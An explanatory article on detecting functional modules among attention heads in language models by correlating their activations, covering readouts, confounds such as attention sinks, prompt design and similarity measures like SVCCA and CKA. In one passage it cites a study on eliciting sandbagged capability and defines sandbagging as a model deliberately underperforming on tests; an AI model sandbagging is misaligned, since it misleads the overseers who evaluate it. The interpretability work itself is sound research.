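# Detecting functional modules among attention heads from correlated activations

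## What a functional module of attention heads is

A functional module of attention heads is a group of heads in a transformer language model that work together on some computation. An attention head is one of the parallel units in a transformer layer that move information between the words of a text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used to test interpretability methods, has 144 heads, and larger models can have thousands. The division of labour among heads forms during training rather than being designed by engineers, so researchers have to find out afterwards which heads work together.

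One way to find modules is to record every head's activity over many prompts and group the heads whose activity rises and falls together. This needs no prior guess about how the model does its task. But the activity of heads can be correlated for several reasons, and only some of them involve the heads working together.

### What a head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its result to. A layer consists of an attention block, which contains the heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Information can therefore move between positions only through the heads.

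Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard equations. Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$ when a layer begins. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

The head then takes the dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

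$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad s \le t$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The full table of weights $A$ is the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends" from $t$ to $s$ when $A_{t,s}$ is large. Last, the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, which gives the output that it adds to the residual stream:

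$$o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while its values and $W_O$ determine what it moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two functions are separable. A head's activity can therefore change between prompts because it attends somewhere else, or because it attends to the same place and moves something different.

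### Why a head directly affects only later layers

All the heads in a layer start from the same residual stream, and the layer adds their outputs together:

$$x_t^{\text{after attention}} = x_t + \sum_h o_t^{h}$$

The MLP then adds its own result, and the next layer starts from the new sum. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none of them receives another's output. A head's output reaches the MLP of its own layer and the layers after that. So on a fixed prompt, two heads in the same layer can't affect each other, even if they correlate perfectly.

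A later head can read an earlier head's output through its query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

Being in a later layer makes such an effect possible but doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads did not compose substantially with any other head.

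Many current models also depart from the plain scheme. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several query heads share one set of keys and values (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *HydraHead*). This sharing alone will tend to make those heads resemble each other.

### Two known cases of cooperation

The smallest well-understood module is a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences. If a text has contained "Harry Potter" once, the next "Harry" should make "Potter" more likely. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at the position of "Potter" that "Harry" came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Potter" and raises the probability of that word. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer is not enough, because "Potter"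 and the second "Harry" initially share no information.

Elhage and colleagues found the pair by analyzing the model's weights. They calculated how strongly each second-layer head reads the output of each first-layer head, and saw that one first-layer head feeds several second-layer heads through their keys. (A software bug distorted their diagram of these scores, and they later added a corrected one.) They then ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the second-layer heads attended where the theory predicted.

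For larger models, where reading the weights is much harder, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the attended token's score. They rated their evidence that such heads drive in-context learning, the improvement of predictions as the context grows, as causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones. Interventions have since supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of all induction heads to zero in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced accuracy on synthetic token sequences to chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads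 had little effect. In a model with 3 billion parameters, removing the induction heads greatly reduced accuracy, but it stayed above chance.

The other, far larger case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", and worked backwards from the output using path patching. For each head in turn, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what the head sends along one path with what it sends on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls a lot, the head matters on that path.

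They found the name movers by looking at the paths that lead directly to the output. They then looked at paths into the name movers' queries to find the S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), and continued this way back to the early layers. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
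| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Copy names with the opposite sign |
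| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name when the name movers are missing |

Tan and colleagues still describe this circuit as the "canonical worked example", and it is the obvious check for a grouping method. It is an imperfect answer key, though, because its list of heads is incomplete. With everything outside the circuit switched off, GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference.

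The induction heads' output also has an unusual use here. It indicates the position of the first "John", whereas in the Harry Potter example it supplied the next word. Which other heads a head works with and what its output is used for both depend on the task.

### Three reasons why heads vary together

A head's readout is a number that represents its activity on one prompt. Two heads co-vary when their readouts tend to change together across prompts, whatever the cause. The causes fall into three groups.

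Heads may be coupled, meaning that one head passes results to another and so causally affects its activity. For example, the S-inhibition heads write a signal into the residual stream, and the name movers' queries read this signal, which shifts the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary". If the S-inhibition signal is weak on a prompt, we would expect the name movers to attend less sharply.

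Heads may do the same job and be able to replace each other. All three name movers copy names. When Wang and colleagues fed a name through each one's value and output matrices, it came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They then removed all three, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They counted eight of these as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours "John", and one appears to track the subject of the clause. Correlating activations in the intact model would probably group the first four with the name movers and could well miss the rest, so correlation doesn't reliably show which heads can replace each other.

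Heads may also correlate merely because they respond to the same thing in the input. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole passage at once. They found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], a marker that separates pieces of text. Their explanation is that heads attend to [SEP] when their own function does not apply. For instance, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and for most words other than nouns it attends to [SEP]. In support, they showed that changing the amount of attention to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's predictions. Two heads with unrelated functions could therefore correlate strongly because both attend to [SEP] on the same words. The text would then be their common driver, a feature of the input that affects both.

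These causes occur together in real circuits. Name mover 10.0 has the same function as 9.6 and 9.9 and is one layer above them, so it can also receive their output. Two induction heads in one layer cannot affect each other, but they may both depend on the same previous-token head.

### Why a community is not yet a functional module

Researchers who follow this approach build a head graph, a network whose nodes are heads and whose links are measured co-variation. An algorithm then finds communities, which are groups of heads with stronger links to each other than to the rest. A community is a pattern in the recordings, and calling it a functional module is a further claim about what the heads do for the computation, which the graph alone cannot support. All three causes of co-variation produce communities. Heads that pass results along a chain form a module in the full sense. Heads that do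 the same job can also reasonably be called a module, since their outputs add up to one result, but idle BERT heads cannot.

Conversely, a real module can fail to produce a community. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' main dataset contains a repeated name. Any part of a head's output that signals only that a name is repeated is therefore constant across the dataset, so it cannot correlate with anything.

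Heads can also be grouped by function. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on five tasks together and scored each head by how sensitive the loss on a task is to switching that head off. They then removed the top 30% of heads for each task. Accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 94.5% to 80.0% without that task's own top heads, to 86.5% without the top heads for sentiment analysis, and only to 93.7% without a random 30%. These groups are defined by the heads' effect on the task's loss, whether or not their activations correlate. A community of heads counts as a functional module only if it passes a similar test by ablation, which means removing or replacing a head's output to see what changes.

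### Earlier attempts

The approach is modeled on brain imaging, where neuroscientists correlate the signals of brain regions over time and group the regions into networks. They call the statistical dependence between these signals functional connectivity, which does not imply causation.

In a landmark 2019 study, Clark and colleagues clustered BERT's 144 attention heads. For every pair of heads, they summed over all tokens the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the heads' attention distributions. They then plotted the heads in two dimensions so that distances matched these sums as closely as possible. Several clear clusters appeared, and heads in the same layer often lay close together. This method measures whether heads attend to the same tokens, not whether their activations vary together. An S-inhibition head and a name mover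 attend to different words, so they would sit far apart on such a map even though one drives the other. Heads in the same layer can also differ sharply on another measure, as Tan and colleagues found when they examined how much each head contributes to the correct answer on a retrieval task.

Other researchers have asked whether neural networks are modular at all. Around 2021, Filan, Hod and colleagues clustered neurons, at first by the weights between them, and tested whether the clusters were specialised. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post, objects that such weight graphs suit simple networks but fit attention badly. It instead compares the activations of two of Meta's OPT models on ten texts (news articles, machine-learning papers and code). Texts of the same type often gave similar activations in some layers, but the post reports no strong evidence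 for or against modules. Its main comparison was between texts and used whole layers, so it could not have shown which heads belong together.

### The steps of the analysis

1. Choose the prompts, and record a readout for every head on each of them.
2. Measure the co-variation of every pair of heads.
3. Remove the part that comes only from shared input.
4. Compare prompts that require the computation with matched prompts that do not.
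5. Build the head graph and sort the heads into communities.
6. Check the communities against a null model, an explicit account of what the data would look like without the claimed structure.
7. Intervene on the heads of a community and see whether the computation suffers as it should.

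## Choosing prompts and recording each head's activity

Unlike brain regions, which fluctuate even while a person lies still in a scanner, attention heads show the same activity at each token every time the model runs on the same text, apart from rounding errors. The variation used to compute correlations must therefore come from differences between texts or between tokens within a text. The first step of the analysis is to build a table with one row per observation and one column per head. Its contents depend on which prompts are run and what is recorded from each head.

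### The length of a head's output

Write $z_t$ for a head's weighted average of value vectors, before the output matrix $W_O$:

$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The simplest readout is the length, or L2 norm, of $z_t$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) have a model write 100 tokens in response to each prompt and record this length at every token. This gives each head a series of 100 numbers per prompt, which suits brain-imaging methods that take one signal per region. The researchers acknowledge that reducing $z_t$ to a single number is a simplification.

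As an example of what it can miss, suppose head B, in a later layer, reads the first coordinate of head A's output and writes twice that number.

| Prompt | Output of A | Length of A | Output of B | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | 5 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 5 | (8, 0) | 8 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 5 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| 4 | (0, 5) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

B depends entirely on A, and the correlation between A's first coordinate and B's length is exactly 1. But A's length never changes, so the correlation between the two lengths is undefined. A name mover that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "Tom" on the next could behave like A.

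The length also has no sign, so the lengths for a name mover and a negative name mover could rise and fall together even though one head raises a name's logit and the other lowers it.

The length also depends on whether a researcher measures it before or after the output matrix $W_O$. The outputs (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have length 5 before the matrix, but if $W_O$ doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, they reach the residual stream with lengths 10 and 0.5. Later heads receive input only from the residual stream, so the length of $W_O z_t$ is a closer measure of the head's contribution. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the length before the output matrix.

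### The full output vector at one position

Recording all of $z_t$ keeps its direction and sign. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) record $z_t$ at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, so each head has one vector per question. (Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.)

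This readout covers only the last token, so it can miss what heads do at earlier positions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the last token is "to". Of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, 17 act there, namely the S-inhibition heads and the three kinds of name mover. The other nine are previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, which act earlier, at the second "John" or at the token just after the first. They still produce an output at "to", but it may be unrelated to their role in the task. A researcher who recorded only the last token could easily conclude that these nine heads don't belong to the module.

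Vectors are also harder to compare than single numbers, because the fifth coordinate of one head's $z_t$ has no particular relation to the fifth coordinate of another's. Correlating them coordinate by coordinate is therefore meaningless.

### Query vectors

In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) record each head's query at every token of the model's answer and average these vectors, again giving one vector per question. A query represents the information a head searches for, but doesn't show what the head found or moved. On a fixed text, switching a head off wouldn't change its own queries, because the model computes them before the head has any effect.

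All heads in a layer compute their queries from the same residual stream, so their queries are likely to be somewhat similar even if the heads do unrelated things.

Averaging over the answer hides brief changes in a head's activity. If a head's query shifts by 10 units at one token of a 200-token answer, the average shifts by only 0.05. This readout works well for heads whose behavior shifts for the whole answer, but poorly for a head that acts once, at the token where the model commits to a result.

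### Attention patterns

Clark and colleagues' map of BERT compared heads by their attention weights $A_{t,s}$. These show where a head takes information from but leave out the vectors it moves, and a large weight on a short vector contributes very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both the weights and the vector lengths in BERT. For the [SEP] marker, the two had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the more attention [SEP] received, the shorter its vector tended to be. Most of [SEP]'s apparent importance disappeared once they multiplied the two. Conversely, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors.

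A complete attention pattern is also awkward to store and compare, since its size grows with the square of the prompt's length. A shortcut is to keep only the largest weight. This discards the weight's location, so a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on one word has the same readout as a head that puts 0.9 on another. The readout is also unreliable for heads that are doing nothing.

### Attention resting on the first token

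Since attention weights sum to one, a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still attend somewhere. In BERT it often attends to [SEP], while in models that generate text it usually attends to the first token, which is often a special beginning-of-text marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. They also found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 give it at least 80% of their attention on average, as do 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion one.

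A head's largest attention weight may not show whether the head is active. One head in Google's Gemma 7B attends very sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. Its largest weight is presumably high in both cases, so that weight would barely distinguish them. The length of the head's output would distinguish them, because the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

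Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, use a score that is easy to record alongside any readout. For head $h$ and a prompt of $T$ tokens, it is the average attention on the first token:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{h}_{t,1}$$

In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, removing a single high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but removing some low-scoring heads, also one at a time, reduced it. This suggests that many high-scoring heads are idle on such questions. It is weaker evidence that they are useless, because other heads can compensate when one is removed, as the backup name movers do. Inactivity may also be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that it keeps tokens from mixing too much information, and when they removed the start marker in Gemma 7B, changing one word disturbed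 the representations of the other tokens much more.

Like [SEP] in BERT, the first token can make unrelated heads correlate simply because they rest at the same time. Researchers should therefore save $S_h$ for every head and prompt, with some caution:

- The score depends on prompt length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens scores 0.29 on a 10-token prompt and 0.05 on a 100-token prompt, so only prompts of similar length are comparable.
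- The sink isn't always the first token. *Surgery* (2026) defines it as whichever token receives the most attention, and finds that its pull varies widely between heads. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), a token repeated many times can attract about as much attention in the intermediate layers as the first token does.
- Leaving out the start marker can change the whole model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the marker always came first. Without it, the share of heads with a strong sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

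### Tokens from one prompt are not independent

Suppose a researcher records two unrelated heads on 100 prompts of 100 tokens each. If the 10,000 tokens were independent observations, the standard error of the heads' correlation, roughly its typical distance from the true value of zero, would be $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. But a head active at one token of a poem is likely to be active at many of the poem's other tokens, so each further token adds less information than an independent observation would.

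To see how much this matters, let $x$ and $y$ be the two heads' readouts, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Their sample correlation $r$ is then roughly the average of the products $xy$ over all tokens. Products from different prompts are independent. Two products from the same prompt have covariance $\rho_x \rho_y$, where $\rho_x$ is the correlation between the first head's readouts at two tokens of one prompt, and $\rho_y$ is the same for the second head. With $n$ prompts of $m$ tokens, adding up the variances and covariances gives

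$$\mathrm{SE}(r) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x \rho_y}{nm}}$$

The table below applies this to 100 prompts of 100 tokens each. The last column shows how many unrelated pairs would pass a 5% significance test if the 10,000 tokens were wrongly treated as independent observations.

| $\rho_x = \rho_y$ | Standard error | Equivalent independent observations | Unrelated pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
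| 0 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.031 | about 1,000 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.061 | about 270 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 100 | 84% |

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. In the third case, about 7,700 of them would look significantly correlated even if no two heads were related. Longer prompts help little, because they can't bring the standard error below $\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y / n}$, and reducing it further requires more prompts.

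The formula assumes that any two tokens in a prompt are equally similar, but in real text nearby tokens are probably more alike than distant ones. A safer way to estimate the standard error is to repeatedly resample whole prompts with replacement, recompute the correlation for each sample, and measure how much it varies. Alternatively, the researcher can average each head's readout over each prompt and work with the resulting 100 rows, one per prompt.

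Averaging over a prompt hides which tokens a head fires at. If two heads are both more active on code than on prose but fire at different tokens within the code, their prompt averages correlate, while their token readouts within a prompt may not. To study only the variation within prompts, a researcher can subtract each prompt's mean from its token readouts. But comparing heads at the same token can miss links between heads that work at different positions. For example, the previous-token head acts at "Potter" and the induction head at the second "Harry".

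Prompts can also be related to each other. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, and publish all of them. All ten grammar prompts begin "Correct the error:", and all ten tagging prompts ask the model to identify the parts of speech in a sentence. The study therefore has 6,000 token readouts per head but at most 60 independent prompts, and probably fewer. Where prompts share a template, the resampling should draw them together as a group.

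### Other properties to record

Several other features of a text can change the activity of many heads at once. Researchers can remove the influence of these features later only if they save them with the readouts.

Token position and prompt length affect a head's output even when the head does nothing interesting. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $k$ tokens whose value vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, its output is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ as long as one value vector. This ratio is about a half at the fourth token and a tenth at the hundredth. The output lengths of two such heads would correlate across positions only because both average over more tokens at later positions.

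Word frequency has a similar effect. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from common to rare and found that a word's rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed value vector, averaged over all BERT's heads, but only 0.06 with attention weight. Heads that read the same rare word may therefore produce longer outputs together. This would appear in output lengths but probably not in attention patterns. Other models may differ.

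Each prompt needs a label for its template and topic. The template is especially important when activity is read at the last token, because it often determines that token. If half the prompts end in a question mark and half in "Answer:", this difference alone could produce a large block of correlated heads. For multiple-choice questions, the correct letter is also worth recording. Niyigaba and colleagues balance their question sets by answer, but the letter still changes from one question to the next, which could affect the activity of every head that helps produce it.

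### Prompts decide which modules can appear

A group of heads shows no co-variation if the prompts never exercise it, or if they all exercise it equally. For instance, let two heads have a readout of 1 on prompts that contain code and 0 on the rest, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a share $p$ of the prompts contains code, the correlation between the heads is

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + 0.09}$$

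This gives a correlation of 0.74 if half the prompts contain code, 0.50 if 10% do, 0.10 if 1% do, and zero if none or all do. The heads are the same in every case, so a weak link in a head graph may only mean that the relevant prompts were rare.

A broad mixture of prompts can reveal more modules, but it also makes heads correlate merely because they respond to the same topic. A narrow set reduces that problem but hides modules whose activity stays constant across the prompts. Niyigaba and colleagues use 400 MMLU questions, which cover many subjects in one format. Heads that handle the format, say by matching options to letters, might be about equally active on every question and so hard to detect.

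The difficulty of the prompts also matters. Huang and colleagues take 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a set of abstract puzzles with hidden rules, half from the easiest level and half from the next. They leave out the two hardest levels because open models often fail there, which makes the answers unreliable for studying reasoning. This is reasonable, but heads that contribute only to harder puzzles are then unlikely to be detected. Huang and colleagues also build graphs from school mathematics, school science and MMLU questions. Repeating the analysis on different material like this is probably the best protection against a badly chosen set of prompts.

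When a model generates tokens during recording, its own output becomes part of its input. Two models given the same prompt will usually generate different answers, and their heads' activity may differ only because the texts differ. Running both models on the same fixed text avoids this problem.

### What a study should report

Readers need enough detail to work out what could have varied and what the readout could have missed:

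- **Model:** the exact version, and whether the prompts included its start marker.
- **Token position:** which tokens contributed, whether they came from the prompt or the answer, and whether the researchers averaged over them.
- **Readout:** its formula, including whether the output is from before or after $W_O$. Many models rotate queries according to token position, so a study of queries should say whether it recorded them before or after this rotation.
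- **Prompts:** their number, source and templates, and ideally their full text. The number of tokens is no substitute for the number of prompts.
- **Normalisation:** every subtraction and rescaling before the comparison.

Normalisation can change the result considerably. Niyigaba et al. and Huang et al. subtract each head's average vector across questions, so that a large constant output doesn't count as shared activity. Halevi, Tzach et al. (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, instead compare a head's output vectors at different tokens by their raw dot product, which depends on both the vectors' lengths and how closely their directions match. An ordinary correlation rescales every head to the same variance, so a resting head whose output length varies by 0.01 counts as much as an active head whose output length varies by 10, and tiny fluctuations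 can produce strong links. Publishing each head's original variance would let readers spot such links.

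## Measuring how strongly two heads vary together

Once every head has a readout for every prompt, a similarity measure reduces the readouts of each pair of heads to one number. This number becomes the weight of the link between the two heads in the head graph. The choice of measure depends mainly on whether each readout is a single number or a vector.

### Correlating single numbers

For single numbers, such as output lengths, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If two heads have readouts $x_p$ and $y_p$ on prompt $p$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

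$$r = \frac{\sum_p (x_p - \bar{x})(y_p - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_p (x_p - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_p (y_p - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two heads' readouts follow a straight line. A single extreme prompt can dominate it. Suppose two heads' readouts have mean zero, variance one and no correlation over 99 prompts, and both readouts are 10 on the hundredth. Their correlation over all 100 prompts is 0.50.

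Spearman's rank correlation replaces each readout by its rank among the head's readouts and then applies the same formula, which gives only about 0.03 in this example. It also equals 1 whenever one head's readout always rises with the other's, even if the relationship is curved. This suits attention weights, which tend to flatten out because they can't exceed one. But if the hundredth prompt is the only one that exercises a module, its extreme value is the evidence for that module, and ranking hides how extreme it is.

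Both measures can miss a relation that changes direction. If head B becomes active whenever head A's readout is unusually high or unusually low, both correlations can be zero.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat negative correlations. A head that is active only on code and a head that is active only on prose will correlate negatively, even if they never work together. Taking the absolute value of the correlation would give them a strong link.

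### Canonical correlation for vectors

Since the coordinates of two heads' vectors do not correspond to each other, canonical correlation analysis searches for the best way to compare them. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two heads' vectors, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's average. The method looks for a weighted sum of each head's coordinates such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

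$$\rho_1 = \max_{w_x,\, w_y} \mathrm{corr}(X w_x,\; Y w_y)$$

It then finds a second pair of sums that correlate as strongly as possible while being uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The correlations of these pairs, $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$, are the canonical correlations. They lie between 0 and 1, because flipping the sign of one sum's weights turns a negative correlation into a positive one. If each head has only one coordinate, the single canonical correlation is the absolute value of Pearson's correlation.

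Canonical correlation can find links between heads that comparing output lengths would miss. In the earlier example, head B's output was twice the first coordinate of head A's output, while the length of A's output stayed constant. Canonical correlation gives all its weight to that coordinate, so the correlation is 1.

The search has so much freedom that researchers usually reduce the vectors' dimensions first. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much a head's vectors vary along them, and researchers keep only the top ones. This step and the search together form SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. Huang and colleagues keep the fewest directions that cover 99% of each head's variance. Niyigaba and colleagues keep the same number, $K$, for every head.

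SVCCA captures only linear relations. It also gives equal weight to every direction that remains after the reduction, so a direction with 2% of a head's variance can produce as strong a canonical correlation as one with 60%.

### Combining the correlations into one link weight

SVCCA in its original form averages the canonical correlations. The two head studies instead add them up after a transformation. Niyigaba and colleagues use

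$$S = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{k} \log\left(1 - \rho_k^2\right)$$

If the two heads' readouts are jointly Gaussian, this sum is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one head's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. The assumption probably fails for heads that switch between resting and working, since the distribution of their readouts would have two peaks. Niyigaba and colleagues note that the sum still measures linear dependence when the readouts aren't jointly Gaussian.

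Huang and colleagues add up Fisher z values:

$$S = \sum_k \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{1 + \rho_k}{1 - \rho_k}$$

Statisticians normally use Fisher's transformation to make the sampling errors of different correlations comparable. Huang and colleagues use it only because it gives extra weight to strong correlations. For a pair of heads with canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the two formulas give:

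| Canonical correlation | Information term | Fisher z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.830 | 1.472 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Sum | 0.98 | 2.12 |

The two terms in each row differ by exactly $\log(1 + \rho)$. Both grow without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, so Huang and colleagues cap the correlations just below 1. For weak correlations, the information term is about $\rho^2/2$ and Fisher's z is about $\rho$, so many weak correlations add up to much more in the Fisher sum.

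The choice of sum can change which pair of heads has the stronger link. Suppose one pair has canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The information sum is higher for the first pair (0.84 against 0.67), while the Fisher sum is higher for the second (2.08 against 1.67). Both studies keep only the strongest quarter of links, so ranking the links differently can produce a different graph.

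### Strong correlations from pure noise

Canonical correlation picks the best match among all possible weighted sums, so it finds some correlation even between unrelated heads. A result in random matrix theory known as Wachter's law gives the size of this effect. For two unrelated heads with $K$ retained directions each and $n$ independent prompts, the largest canonical correlation approaches

$$\rho_{\max} = 2\sqrt{c\,(1 - c)}, \qquad c = \frac{K}{n}$$

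as $K$ and $n$ grow in proportion. With 20 directions and 400 prompts, $c$ is 0.05 and the formula gives 0.44, though a typical sample of this size gives slightly less. At $c = 0.5$, for example with 200 directions and 400 prompts, it reaches 1, a perfect correlation between two heads that have nothing to do with each other.

Chance also inflates the link weights, because all the canonical correlations contribute to them. For two unrelated heads and 400 prompts, the same law implies roughly these values:

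| Directions kept per head | Largest correlation | Information sum | Fisher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 2.2 | 11.5 |

With 20 directions, pure noise gives a Fisher sum of 3.9, well above the 2.12 for the pair of heads with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

The inflation would matter less if it were the same for every pair, as it roughly is with Niyigaba and colleagues' fixed $K$, since a graph of the strongest links depends only on their order. But with a 99% rule, a head whose activity is spread over many directions keeps more of them, and its links are inflated more. Two unrelated heads with 40 directions each would get a Fisher sum of about 11.5, while two heads with 20 directions each and one genuine correlation of 0.9 would get only about 5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sum depends on the number of directions,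 but neither study reports how many it kept or describes a correction for chance. Some of the structure in Huang and colleagues' graphs could therefore reflect how varied each head's queries are.

Chance correlations between heads are larger when the prompts resemble each other. If 400 prompts from a few templates carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the largest correlation expected by chance, using 20 directions per head, rises from 0.44 to 0.80.

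Computing the correlations on held-out data removes most of the inflation. The researcher splits the prompts into two halves, finds the directions and weights on one half, and computes the correlations on the other. Prompts from the same template should stay in the same half. For unrelated heads, the held-out correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07 for 200 prompts. A small bias remains if the researcher uses the information formula, because squaring turns negative noise into positive noise. With 20 directions, this bias is about 0.05, a tenth of the original inflation. Splitting also leaves fewer prompts in each half, which makes weak but real links harder to find.

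Alternatively, the researcher can shuffle the order of one head's prompts, so that its vector for one question is paired with the other head's vector for a different question, and recompute the link weight. Repeating this many times gives the weights that chance alone produces for that pair, and the researcher subtracts their average from the measured weight. Shuffling leaves each head's own activity unchanged, so this correction works even when heads keep different numbers of directions. Both corrections remove only chance correlation. If two heads respond to the same feature of the prompt, their correlation is real and will persist on held-out data. The researcher still needs a further test over all pairs to decide which of the thousands of corrected links are significant.

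### Linear centered kernel alignment

Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, in 2019. It compares which prompts look alike to each head. After subtracting the head's average vector, the researcher takes the dot product of its vectors for every two prompts $p$ and $q$, which gives a table $A_{pq} = x_p \cdot x_q$ for the first head and $B_{pq} = y_p \cdot y_q$ for the second. Linear CKA measures how well the two tables match:

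$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{p,q} A_{pq} B_{pq}}{\sqrt{\sum_{p,q} A_{pq}^2 \, \sum_{p,q} B_{pq}^2}}$$

CKA lies between 0 and 1. For heads with a single coordinate, it equals the square of Pearson's correlation, so a CKA of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7.

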